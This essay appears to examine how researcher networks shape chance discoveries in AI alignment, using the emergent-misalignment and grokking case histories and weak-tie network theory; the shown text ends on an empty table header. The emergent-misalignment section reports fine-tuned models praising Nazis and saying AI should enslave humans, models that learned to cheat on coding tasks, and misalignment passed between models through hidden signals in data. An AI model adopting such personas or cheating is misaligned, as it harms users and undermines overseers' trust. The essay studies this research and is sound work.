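# How community structure shapes chance discovery in alignment research

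## What chance discovery is and how alignment research is organised

A chance discovery is a finding that researchers were not looking for, or reached by an unplanned route, and whose value somebody recognised. This is also called serendipity, and penicillin is the best-known example. Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, has produced chance discoveries too. One is emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer starts to misbehave in unrelated ways. Sociologists have long suspected that chance discoveries depend partly on how researchers are connected: who shares a building, who meets at conferences, who reads whose work and who may publish. If they are right, a field can change its odds of making such discoveries by changing how its researchers are connected.

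### The word and its four types

The English writer Horace Walpole coined "serendipity" in a letter of 1754. He took the word from a fairy tale about three princes of Serendip, an old name for Sri Lanka, who kept discovering, "by accidents and sagacity", things they had not set out to learn. One prince worked out that a mule blind in the right eye had travelled the road before him, because the grass had been eaten only on the left.

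The sociologists Robert K. Merton and Elinor Barber wrote a history of the word "serendipity" in 1958, which came out in English only in 2004. Heinze's (2005) review of the book, *Pattern of accidental discoveries in science*, highlights a change of meaning in the 1930s, when the Harvard physiologist Walter Cannon brought the word into science. Collectors and literary people had used it for the lucky find itself, whereas scientists treated the find as a first step that led them to look for an explanation. Merton's 1948 definition includes this further step. It requires the observation to be unanticipated and anomalous, and to give someone occasion to develop a new theory or extend an old one.

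Merton also thought Walpole was too strict in excluding anything the discoverer had been seeking. Goodyear was looking for heat-proof rubber but found it by accident, and it seems perverse to exclude that. Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, took up this point after spending six months in Merton's archive, finding 118 examples there and hundreds more in the literature it led to. Yaqub sorts them by whether the researchers had a defined problem in mind and which problem the find solved. The four resulting types are named after Merton, Walpole, the American science administrator Vannevar Bush and the economist Paula Stephan.

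| Type | What the researchers sought | What the find solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertonian | A defined problem | That same problem, by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear, after ten years of trying to make rubber withstand heat, let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
| Walpolian | A defined problem | A different problem | In 1897 Eduard Buchner, who wanted to extract proteins from bacteria for immunisation, found that yeast extract ferments sugar without whole cells |
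| Bushian | Nothing in particular | An existing problem | In 1879 Constantin Fahlberg, studying the general properties of sugar, noticed a sweet taste on his hands and traced it to saccharin |
| Stephanian | Nothing in particular | A problem nobody had posed yet | In 1820 Hans Christian Oersted saw a compass needle move whenever he switched on a current; the telegraph came later |

The boundaries between the types are not sharp, as Yaqub admits. A sugar import company paid for Fahlberg's programme, so his search was perhaps less aimless than it looks. Goodyear's discovery at the stove, taken alone, could be classed as Bushian. The examples may also be unreliable, since Merton suspected that many of these anecdotes were exaggerated or simply legends, and Yaqub asked only that they be plausible. The taxonomy is useful for distinguishing cases but doesn't show how often each type occurs.

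Two of the four types of serendipity, the Mertonian and the Walpolian, arise in research with a definite target. This counts against the argument, made by Bush and still made by defenders of basic science, that serendipity is a reason not to steer research towards set goals. Nearly everyone in alignment is working towards a practical end. The field can still have chance discoveries, but one would expect most of them to be of these two types.

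### From accident to discovery in four steps

The physicist Irving Langmuir, whom Merton and Barber quote, held that nobody can plan a discovery, but that one can organise a laboratory so that things are more likely to happen in it. To see what organising could change, we can split a chance discovery into four steps: someone meets something unexpected, someone recognises that it may matter, someone follows it up, and others learn of it.

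When people praise chance encounters, they usually have in mind the step of meeting something unexpected, and contact between groups can clearly make that happen more often. Judah Folkman's team was looking for substances that stop tumours from growing their own blood vessels. The team got its first from a fungus that had contaminated a culture dish, and a second, more effective one, by Yaqub's account, from a chance encounter at a conference. In another of Yaqub's cases, poultry farmers contacted Peyton Rous, and the discovery that viruses can transmit cancer followed.

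Recognising the value of a chance observation is harder than making one. In 1912 about 500 people heard William Ramsay lecture and watched him pass electricity through newly discovered gases, which glowed in vivid colours. Only Georges Claude saw that the effect could be used to make a commercial lamp. Louis Pasteur's remark that chance favours the prepared mind is usually quoted about such stories, but it doesn't specify what preparation consists of. *Serendipity in Science* (Nahm, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues, 2023) describes two camps, one holding that the prepared mind is open and free of commitments, and the other that it is experienced and knows one subject deeply.

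A third possibility is to rely on somebody else's preparation. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson could make sense of the background radiation they had picked up only after they contacted physicists. Peter Agre kept finding an unwanted protein while trying to isolate a blood-group antigen, and took it for a contaminant until a haematology professor suggested that it might be a channel through the cell membrane. Heinze retells Merton's favourite case, in which Francis Crick and James Watson happened to share an office with the crystallographer Jerry Donohue, who told them that the chemical formulae in their textbooks were wrong. Crick and Watson were already looking for the structure of DNA, and their luck was in sharing an office with Donohue. The philosopher Samantha Copeland observes that most philosophical accounts of discovery put the important steps inside one person's head and pass over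 the encounter itself. It is hard to describe Agre's discovery that way, because the key suggestion came from someone else.

Following up a chance observation takes time, money, skill and often a superior's permission. A master's student named Scott reported that a secretion from the pancreas controls sugar metabolism, but Scott's supervisor dismissed the observation, edited the article before publication, and wrote years later to apologise. By contrast, Howard Florey and Ernst Chain worked with the companies Merck and Pfizer to turn Alexander Fleming's mould into a mass-produced drug, helped by a laboratory aide, Mary Hunt, who spotted a far more potent strain on a rotten cantaloupe. Contact between researchers can bring missing skills together, but it would not have helped Scott much, because the obstacle was the supervisor.

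The background radiation is also an example of a finding that did not reach people who could have used it. George Gamow had predicted the radiation two decades before Penzias and Wilson detected it, but they did not know of his prediction.

Contact between groups could help at any of the four steps. The case looks strongest for recognition, because an outsider may already know what the oddity is, and weakest for follow-up. Contact can also do harm. Yaqub suspects that close-knit and uniform networks make serendipity rarer by encouraging groupthink, but the support for this comes mostly from social psychology, and Yaqub calls such ideas tricky to test.

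### Who does alignment research, and where it appears

Alignment research is technical work on getting AI systems to do what people intend and detecting when they do not. Most surveys and head counts cover the somewhat wider field of technical AI safety, which Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) defines as work to prevent large unintended harm from future AI systems.

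It is a small field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts it at about 600 full-time equivalents in 67 active organisations, up from an estimated 300 in 2022, with another 500 or so people in policy, governance and advocacy. The fitted growth rate for the technical side is 21% a year, which would give roughly 730 for 2026. These are some of the entries, by kind of organisation:

| Kind of organisation | Estimated full-time equivalents, 2025 |
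|---|---|
| Frontier labs (companies that train the most capable models) | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 |
| Universities | Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, David Bau's interpretability group 12, Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 |
| Non-profits | METR, which evaluates models, 31; Redwood Research 10 |
| Government institutes | UK AI Security Institute 50 |

The figures for the companies are almost certainly too low. They are based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles, published output and ultimately an intuitive guess, and readers of the analysis immediately objected to them. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a digest of Parmy Olson's (2026) column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, reports that Olson counted about 373 people working on safety among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with some 200 at OpenAI alone. That is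 more than four times the 85 in the table. Much of the gap must come from what counts as safety work. The lower figure includes only teams that work full-time on advancing technical safety or interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), while the higher one has no stated definition. On either count, the labs are large by this field's standards, and much of what their staff learn stays inside the companies.

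University groups are mostly small and built around one professor. Government institutes test models and try to set common priorities. Singapore's institute hosts on its website *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose sections range from system evaluations to the risk of losing control of AI.

Fellowship programmes pair newcomers with experienced mentors for some months. Their formal entry requirements are often loose. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists programmes that pay a stipend or cover costs, and most of them ask for neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collects the projects offered by four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and treats each project as a bet by senior people on where the field should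 go. Fellows therefore usually start with a target that someone else has chosen. Independent researchers, who work alone or on grants, are the hardest group to count because a census of organisations misses most of them.

Alignment researchers publish their results in many places. Many papers go first to arXiv, a free server where researchers post work before a journal has reviewed it, and some go on to the big machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Safety researchers also meet at these conferences. The organisers of a safety gathering at ICLR expected at least 150 people, after earlier ones had drawn between 150 and 300. Companies publish on their own sites, and Arb Research notes that OpenAI now puts much of its public safety work into system cards, the long documents that accompany a new model. Researchers also post on two linked web forums, LessWrong, which is open to a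 broad public, and the Alignment Forum, which is for specialists. Results also circulate less formally in shared drafts and on chat servers, which Arb Research largely left out of its survey.

*Researching Alignment Research* (2022) attributes the scatter of alignment research to a wish for speed, and says that as a result the field is opaque and young researchers have trouble finding their way in. This scatter both helps and hinders chance discovery. An odd result can reach strangers within hours of someone noticing it, but only if they happen to read the right site.

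### How to tell whether contact makes a difference

If researchers who attend many workshops also make many surprising finds, the workshops may be the reason. Or curious, well-funded people may both travel more and find more, in which case inviting everyone else would achieve little. Assigning workshop places by lottery would show whether the workshops make a difference, but organisers seldom want to do that. The next best option is a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes conditions for some people and not others, much as a lottery would.

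As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a burst pipe forces ten laboratories to move into a building they share with strangers, while ten similar laboratories elsewhere stay put. A researcher then counts the papers that each set writes with outside groups.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories that moved | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| Laboratories that stayed | 12 | 15 | +3 |

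Joint papers rose from 10 to 16 among the movers and from 12 to 15 among the stayers. Difference-in-differences subtracts the stayers' change from the movers' change, which gives an estimate of three extra papers from the move: (16 − 10) − (15 − 12) = 3. The movers' increase of six doesn't account for the rise that also occurred among the stayers, and the gap of one paper between the groups after the move doesn't account for the movers' lower starting level.

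The estimate assumes that without the burst pipe the movers would also have gained three papers. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the two sets' paper counts rose and fell together in earlier years. If the movers had already been gaining five papers a year, the true effect would be nearer one. The new building may also have better equipment, in which case the estimate would mix the effect of the equipment with the effect of having new neighbours. Or some of the movers' new partners may work in the laboratories that stayed, which would raise the comparison figure and make the effect look too small.

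In some natural experiments, the event affects everyone eventually, but at different times. Nahm and colleagues studied one in which North American university libraries adopted a new rule for shelving journals at various dates between 1979 and 1989. They compared universities that had adopted the rule with those that had not yet done so.

### Why studies count something other than discoveries

The invented table counts joint papers, and most real studies count something similar, because no register of chance discoveries exists. Yaqub gives several reasons why one would be hard to compile. Scientific papers leave out dead ends and accidents; Richard Feynman used his Nobel lecture to describe how his work had really gone because journals had no room for it. Some researchers don't mention luck for fear of looking less competent. An oddity that nobody follows up usually leads to no paper. Chance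 discoveries are also hard to date. Roy Plunkett was looking for a refrigerant when he made Teflon, and a count taken in the first year would have missed it because it was too expensive to be useful. It was later used to seal equipment for the atomic bomb project and, decades on, to coat frying pans.

The remaining measures are collaborations, citations and novelty scores, and each has its own weakness. A joint paper shows that two groups worked together, but they may have planned all of it. A citation suggests that one author knew of another's work, so citations can help show whether findings spread, but they also flow to people who are already famous, a pattern Merton named the Matthew effect. Novelty scores rate how unusual a paper is, often by how rarely other papers combine the same references. These scores can be high for a mistaken paper with an unusual mix of references and low for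 a real surprise on a familiar topic. Nahm and colleagues had the great strength of almost 2.4 million publications, but still could not tell which of them had begun with an accident.

Alignment research is also hard to measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counts the safety publications of AI companies, and opens with a warning that the count is accurate but may not reflect what one wants to know. Citation data fit this field worse than most because the usual databases index journals and conference papers. If someone posts a surprising finding on LessWrong and three other groups take it up within the month, those databases may never record it.

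## How two surprise findings were made

The people who made two surprise findings, emergent misalignment and grokking, have publicly described how they did so. Grokking is a sudden, long-delayed improvement in a neural network that had seemed only to memorise its examples. It is a finding about machine learning in general, but alignment researchers soon took it up. The papers on both findings barely mention the accidents. The accounts come from interviews, a conference talk and forum posts, so they depend on the memories of people who already knew the outcome.

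### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished language model on a small set of examples. Jan Betley of Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give malicious answers to harmless questions on other subjects. Some answers stated that AI should enslave humans, and others praised the Nazis.

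The first paper came out in February 2025. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, and 5.9% of the time on a larger group of questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave such answers. The extended version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), appeared in Nature in January 2026. It repeats the 20% figure and adds one of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The effect is nearly absent in weaker models. Anyone who quotes a single rate should therefore say which model and questions it applies to. The 5.9% rate is probably the better guide to what someone would see if they came across such a model by chance and asked it whatever came to mind.

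In the team's controls, models trained on secure code showed no such effect, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a computer security class. Betley and colleagues infer that the models generalized from the apparent intention behind the code, since the code was the same.

### A leftover experiment

In the autumn of 2024 the team was studying a different question, whether language models can describe habits they have picked up in training. For instance, a model fine-tuned on risky gambles described its own decisions as bold, although the training data did not contain words like "risk". The team submitted this work to ICLR for its 1 October deadline. It could have published the paper soon afterwards, but decided to strengthen it with more experiments, mainly on detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on bad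 behaviour.

One of the leftovers was a failed experiment, in which the plan was to train a model on insecure code and then ask it whether its code was safe. The code came from a dataset that Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, had made for their paper *Sleeper Agents* (2024). OpenAI lets outsiders fine-tune some of its models but checks their training files first, and its system had rejected the file for this experiment. The experiment was a low priority for Betley, who spent a month on other things before trying again. OpenAI's system eventually accepted a version of the file.

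The fine-tuned model rated the security of its own code at 15 out of 100 when asked, which fit the earlier results. Betley also asked how well aligned the model was with human values. That question was not part of the plan, and Betley says he does not know why he asked it. The model answered 40 out of 100, as Quanta Magazine reports, and Betley remembers being surprised that this was so far below the original model's answers.

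Betley mentioned the low score to his wife, Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist at the Warsaw University of Technology. She suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe, and it refused. They went on to more innocent questions, though a refusal looks like good behaviour and they could reasonably have stopped there. When they asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, one of the answers was plainly misaligned.

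The refusal turned out to be typical. Betley and colleagues later compared their insecure-code models with jailbroken models, which were fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, and found that the jailbroken models didn't show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models still refuse most harmful requests but give malicious answers to other questions, so the first check on the odd score tested for the wrong fault.

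Betley also gave a shorter version of the story on X. The blogger thezvi reproduced it in *On Emergent Misalignment* the week of the release. In this version, the earlier project had shown that models describe their learned behaviour fairly well, and this model described itself as misaligned, so the team checked. That makes the finding sound much less like luck. Both versions can be true, and the shorter one explains why anyone took a score of 40 seriously. The team had just spent months learning to trust such self-descriptions, and someone without that experience might well have dismissed the score as noise.

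The longer version lists points at which the team could have missed the finding. They could have published in October, or Betley could have given up on the rejected file. The effect is very weak with 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, so they would probably have missed it with a smaller dataset. Betley also couldn't have known how much the choice of model mattered. The team used OpenAI's models partly because the fine-tuning service was convenient, and one of those models happened to show the effect most clearly.

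### How many answers someone has to read

The question about three thoughts, in the wording the team finally settled on, draws a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time. Betley no longer remembers the original wording, but certainly did not sample a hundred answers to it. If each answer has a chance *p* of showing the effect, independently of the others, then the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* answers is

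1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 5%, the chance of not seeing the effect in ten answers is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance of seeing it at least once is about 40%.

| Answers read | If 1% show the effect | If 5% show it | If 20% show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | Almost 100% |

A researcher who asked the question ten times and moved on would more likely than not have noticed nothing. The chance of getting at least one strange answer passes 50% only at 14 answers. Trying several questions raised the team's odds somewhat, because a strange answer to any of them would have been enough. But someone also had to read the strange answer and not dismiss it as a joke or a glitch, which lowered the odds somewhat.

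Ten strangers who each read ten answers have, together, the same 99% chance of seeing an odd answer as one person who reads a hundred. For this step, a field needs many people trying out fine-tuned models, but they don't have to know one another. Contact could matter afterwards, when whoever got the odd answer has to decide whether to investigate it.

### Did anyone see it coming?

People often say they expected a surprising result, and several did so on X within days. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, had prepared for this. Before releasing the paper, the team gave researchers who did not know the results a long list of plausible ones, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

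In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans calls this "a little survey" and adds that he knows of no theory that had predicted the result. A survey that small can't establish what a whole field believed, but it is better evidence than most discovery stories offer because it recorded people's expectations before they could revise them.

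One of *Nature*'s referees disagreed that the finding was surprising. In the *Peer Review File*, which the journal published with the paper, this referee points out that Arditi and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls refusal, so it should surprise nobody if training on a narrow dataset undoes refusal everywhere. Betley and colleagues replied that refusal concerns harmful requests, whereas their models give malicious answers to harmless ones. The reply looks right, and the napalm test supports it. Another referee found the step from insecure code to misanthropy "very surprising".

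### Who followed it up

The team released its code and data with the paper. By June 2025 researchers at Imperial College London had produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The same month, researchers at OpenAI reported that the training strengthens a "misaligned persona" the model already learned from its original data, and that a little more fine-tuning can reverse the damage. Researchers at Anthropic later found the effect in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks under conditions close to the company's real training. In their reply to the referees, Betley and colleagues counted 72 citations of the paper in just over seven months.

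Shared materials made this easier. The follow-up groups kept using the original evaluation questions, so they could compare rates. Researchers in another line of work also used the insecure-code dataset. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes how they used it to make a misaligned "teacher" model, then tested whether number sequences from the teacher could pass the misalignment on to another model.

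But some of the follow-up came from the original researchers and people who worked with them. Betley and Evans co-wrote two of the later studies that Betley and colleagues cite in Nature. Mia Taylor worked on both of those and on the study of medical, financial and sports advice, which she co-wrote with Neel Nanda, who had earlier worked out what happens in grokking. Open data helped make the response quick, and a small field in which people already knew each other may have helped too, but it is hard to say how much each contributed.

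### A training run that nobody stopped

The setting for grokking was modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 11 + 2 = 1, and on a 97-hour clock, 90 + 10 = 3. A team at OpenAI trained a small neural network on some of the possible sums and their answers, then tested it on the rest. The team represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the inputs didn't show that 5 comes after 4.

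A network trained on a set of sums usually begins by memorising them. It gets those sums right but does no better than chance on others. Researchers call this overfitting and normally end the training there. In a talk in September 2022, the team's leader, Alethea Power, said that one day they got lucky, "and by lucky, I mean forgetful". According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, the person training the network went on holiday and forgot to stop the run. Automatic tests then alerted the rest of the team that the network was getting unseen sums right.

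Accounts of the discovery differ slightly. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards were trying to find out how many examples a model needs before it can add. They accidentally left some experiments running for days rather than hours, and found the result when they came back. This version includes no holiday or automatic tests. The accounts don't contradict each other, but they leave it unclear who noticed the result first, or whether it was a person.

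*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) does not mention the accident. It begins by proposing to study how networks generalise on small datasets, as though that had been the plan all along. Yaqub's complaint that papers leave out accidents applies here.

The paper shows how easy the effect was to miss. In its most dramatic example, a network learning division on a 97-hour clock had nearly mastered its training examples within 1,000 steps. On unseen examples it improved very little until 100,000 steps, and it came close to perfect only near 1,000,000. A researcher who stopped at 10,000 steps, ten times as long as seemed necessary, would have missed it.

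The amount of training data had to be right as well. With plenty of examples, performance on seen and unseen sums rises together, so there is no delay to notice. With too few, the wait for performance on unseen sums to rise would be longer than a holiday. On one of the team's tasks, when the network trained on 25 to 30% of all possible examples, removing one percentage point lengthened the typical wait by 40 to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would make the wait five to eight times as long.

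### An explanation from outside OpenAI

Power and colleagues had plotted the network's internal representations of the numbers and seen that they formed a circle, but had not worked out how the network used it. Nanda, who had recently left Anthropic to work independently, worked that out. In the write-up, Nanda gives reasons why the project matters for alignment, but admits that they came afterwards. The real reason was that Nanda was on holiday and could not stop thinking about the puzzle.

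Nanda and Lieberum (2022) posted the first explanation, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, on the Alignment Forum in August 2022. In January 2023, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave a fuller account in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Three of its five authors were independent researchers and two were at the University of California, Berkeley. They trained a small network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

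The network turns out to add by rotation. Suppose the sum is 100 + 20. On a 113-hour clock each hour takes up about 3.19 degrees, so 100 corresponds to an angle of 318.6 degrees and 20 to one of 63.7. The network combines the two with the rules for sines and cosines of sums that students learn in trigonometry, and gets 382.3 degrees, which is a full turn plus 22.3. It then gives every candidate answer *c* a score,

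score(*c*) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

where *a* and *b* are the numbers to add and *w* is the angle for one hour. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is 7, the right answer, because seven hours take up 22.3 degrees.

One clock isn't enough in practice, because the neighbouring answers 6 and 8 score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied ran five such clocks at once, with hands moving at different speeds, and added up their scores. All five give the right answer their highest score, but their scores for the other answers mostly differ, so the right answer has a clearly higher total. Performance fell to chance when the researchers removed these five components, and improved slightly when they removed all the other components of the same kind instead.

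Once Nanda and colleagues knew what the finished mechanism looked like, they could trace how it formed during training. The network first memorises. It then gradually builds the clocks, while its answers to unseen sums are still poor. Finally, weight decay, which keeps the network's internal numbers small during training, removes the memorised answers. Accuracy on unseen sums jumps in this last phase, when the clocks already exist. Nanda and colleagues hope that such measurements could help predict abrupt changes in larger models, and this is the main link between grokking and alignment.

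The explanation has held up, with limits. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, describes grokking as still the setting in which researchers have demonstrated the method most completely. Later work describes a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, and experiments confirmed two new effects that this account predicted. But a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained many networks on clock arithmetic and could recognise the method in only about 40% of them. Some of those used a variant that the team named "pizza". The explanation also does not apply to the other finding, emergent misalignment. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports that emergent misalignment, unlike grokking, develops in the same way without weight decay and levels off when training continues.

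ICLR accepted the 2023 paper for an oral presentation and placed it in the top 25%. In a later review of the forum post, Nanda guesses that less than half of the benefit in drawing people into the field came from publishing at the conference, and that a popular thread on X did more to make people aware of the work. Peer review made the work more respectable and much clearer, which Nanda credits mostly to Lawrence Chan. This is one person's guess, but it supports the worry that citation databases miss much of how results spread in this field.

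### The two histories side by side

| Step | Emergent misalignment | Grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting something unexpected | Betley asks an unplanned question and gets a low score | Someone forgets to stop a training run |
| Recognising that it may matter | Betley trusts the score because of an earlier project; Sztyber-Betley suggests a test | Automatic tests flag the result, and the OpenAI team sees that it is odd |
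| Following it up | The team runs controls; groups at Imperial, OpenAI and Anthropic extend the work | The OpenAI team repeats it on other tasks; Nanda and co-authors explain it |
| Telling others | Preprint, X, open data, later Nature | Paper and talk; for the explanation, the Alignment Forum, X and ICLR |

Emergent misalignment is Walpolian in Yaqub's terms, because the team was studying one problem and found something relevant to another. Grokking is closer to Mertonian, because the OpenAI team wanted a network that could do arithmetic on unseen numbers and got one in a way it hadn't considered. Both findings fit the expectation that a field with practical aims will mostly produce these two types of chance discovery.

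Neither accident involved anyone from another group, since forgetting a training run and asking a model an idle question require no contact with others. The findings were also recognized through existing contacts. Recognizing emergent misalignment took one researcher with the right recent experience and one person he talked to anyway, while recognizing grokking took a testing script and colleagues on the same project.

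Contact between groups mattered before the accidental discovery of emergent misalignment, but it was indirect. Betley used data from Hubinger and colleagues and a model from OpenAI without having to meet anyone from either group. This was possible because the data was in a form outsiders could use and OpenAI sold access to fine-tuning. Restrictions on either could have prevented the experiment.

Community structure mattered most in the follow-up. Nanda could start on grokking because OpenAI had published it, and could finish because of skills learned at Anthropic, where the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had been a generous mentor. Tom Lieberum reproduced grokking in a simpler network and spotted the repeating patterns that pointed to the answer. The forum post also thanks 25 people for discussions and feedback. Four of them, Vikrant Varma, Rohin Shah, Zac Kenton and János Kramár,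 later wrote the account of competing circuits with one other author. This overlap is the most specific evidence of contact between groups in either history, but it doesn't show that talking to Nanda led the four to their work, since people who comment on a puzzle tend to be already interested in it.

In these two cases, an outsider could take over the follow-up without anyone's permission, because the grokking experiments run on a single graphics processor and the first emergent misalignment paper came with its data. In the older cases, by contrast, outsiders seemed most useful for recognising a find and least useful for following it up. That pattern may well return where follow-up needs a company's unreleased model.

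The histories also show that counting joint papers could be very misleading. The Nature paper lists nine authors at eight institutions in the United States, Britain, Canada and Poland. On a map of co-authors, Truthful AI and Warsaw would look like distant groups that had connected, but the conversation that mattered for the discovery was between a husband and wife.

### The finds that nobody made

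Survivorship bias is the error of drawing a conclusion only from the cases that passed some selection, when including the others would have changed the conclusion. Discovery stories are very prone to it, because a researcher who reads ten harmless answers and stops doesn't know there was anything to find, and so has nothing to report.

As an invented example, suppose 20 teams fine-tune a model as Betley did, and each reads ten answers to a question that reveals the effect 5% of the time. About eight teams will see a strange answer. If two of those eight pursue it, the public hears two stories, and perhaps in both a colleague made a helpful suggestion. These stories do not show that talking to colleagues leads to discoveries, because they do not include how often teams with helpful colleagues make discoveries and how often teams without them do. If the other 18 teams also talked to their colleagues,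 the talking made no detectable difference.

Near misses occasionally come to light. AI companies keep "helpful-only" models, which they train to answer every request, including dangerous ones, so that staff can test what a model could do without safeguards. Evans told 80,000 Hours that some of Anthropic's helpful-only models turned out to be partly misaligned in their own right, a problem related to emergent misalignment. Anthropic had not intended this, and the people using the models in their work did not notice until somebody looked for it.

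Nanda mentions in a footnote that a friend independently came up with the same clock algorithm while exploring grokking. If Nanda had spent that holiday differently, the explanation might have come from someone else a little later. Betley likewise thinks that someone else on the team might have asked the model about its alignment, or about humans and AIs. Multiplying the lucky steps in either history gives a very low probability, but only for that particular route, and there may have been many other routes to the same finding. Luck and contact between researchers may often affect how soon a finding is made more than whether it is made.

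The two cases also cannot show what share of alignment findings began by chance. People retell them because they are good stories, and interviewers seldom ask about the origins of a finding that came from a sensible plan. Asking more discoverers would not fix this bias, but natural experiments avoid it because they also include the people who found nothing.

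## Weak ties on LinkedIn and the co-authorship map of alignment research

Unlike discovery stories, studies of whole networks include the people who found nothing. The most influential idea in these studies, more than fifty years old, is that news from outside a group tends to come through people its members hardly know.

### Why bridges tend to be weak ties

*The Strength of Weak Ties* (Granovetter, 1973) calls a tie between two people strong if they spend a lot of time together, feel strongly about each other, confide in each other and do each other favours. Ties between acquaintances are weak. A bridge is a tie that is the only path between two people, and so between their social circles.

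Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara work closely together in one research group, and Dev and Eva work closely together in another. Cara and Dev met once at a conference and occasionally message each other. Their weak tie is a bridge, the only link between the two groups. If they lose touch, the six pairs of people with one member in each group can no longer reach each other, even through go-betweens. If Ann and Ben fall out, they can still reach each other through Cara.

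If Cara and Dev become close, Cara will have strong ties to both Ann and Dev, and Granovetter argued that Ann and Dev will then very probably get to know each other. One reason is that Cara's time with each of them will overlap. If she spends 60% of her time with Ann and 40% with Dev, and these times are independent, all three will be together 24% of the time. Close friends also tend to be alike, so Ann and Dev have a good chance of getting on, and it is awkward to dislike a good friend's good friend. Once they know each other, a second path connects the groups and the tie between Cara and Dev is no longer a bridge. A weak tie doesn't start this process, so it can remain a bridge for years.

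Granovetter concluded that all bridges are weak ties. This is strictly true only if two people with a close friend in common always know each other, which he admits is an exaggeration. The discovery of emergent misalignment is a partial counterexample, because the tie that mattered was a marriage between researchers at two institutions. Not every weak tie is a bridge, either. If Ben knew Eva slightly, neither of the two acquaintanceships would be a bridge. Researchers who want more bridges in their field therefore have to consider who meets whom, not only how many people meet.

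The evidence in the 1973 paper is thin. Watts, in *Weak Ties and the Origins of Network Science*, suspects that many people who cite it have not read it carefully and would be surprised to find it almost entirely qualitative. Its best-known numbers come from 54 people in a Boston suburb who had found a job through a contact. Nine of them had been seeing that contact at least twice a week, 30 less often but more than once a year, and 15 once a year or less. The middle category is wide enough to include a contact seen every week. Granovetter also reports an objection from a colleague, Donald Light, that most of anyone's ties are weak, so most job tips would come through weak ties even if every tie were equally useful. Granovetter had no data on how many acquaintances people have and left the objection open.

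Granovetter cites an older school survey in which two researchers asked 851 pupils to list their eight best friends in order. The researchers then started from a few pupils and followed the lists from friend to friend. They reached the fewest people through first and second choices and the most through seventh and eighth choices. Best friends name each other, so following the top choices soon leads back to pupils already reached. A surprising result that researchers mention only to their closest colleagues would presumably keep circulating among the same people.

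### Managers whose contacts spanned groups

Granovetter studied who hears the news. Burt (2004), in *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, asked whether people with contacts in several groups also have better ideas. He calls the gaps between groups structural holes and links them to Merton's work on serendipity. In his reading, the creative spark in a chance discovery is "to see bridges where others see holes".

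Burt studied the 673 managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company in 2001. Among the company's 89 most senior supply-chain people, only 15 of 514 working connections ran directly between business units. He surveyed every manager, asking for the one change that would most improve the supply chain and for the people with whom they discussed their work. Two senior managers rated the resulting 455 ideas from 1 to 5 without knowing who had proposed them. They liked a proposal to involve supply-chain staff before the company's engineers had settled on a supplier, and gave the lowest mark to a plea that everyone follow the agreed processes.

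To describe each manager's network, Burt used a score called constraint, which is high when a person's contacts mostly talk to one another. Before some rescaling, the constraint on person *i* is

*C*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*p*ᵢⱼ + Σ_q *p*ᵢ_q *p*_qⱼ)²,

where *p*ᵢⱼ is the share of *i*'s network time that goes to contact *j*, and the inner sum adds the time that reaches *j* indirectly, through a shared contact *q*. If every tie among the five researchers counts equally, Ann gives half her time to Ben and half to Cara, who also talk to each other. Each term is (½ + ½ × ½)² = 0.56, and Ann's total is 1.13. Cara divides her time among three people, one of whom knows neither of the others, and her total is only 0.61.

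| Constraint score (rescaled to a maximum of 100) | Average rating of the idea | Dismissed by both judges |
|---|---|---|
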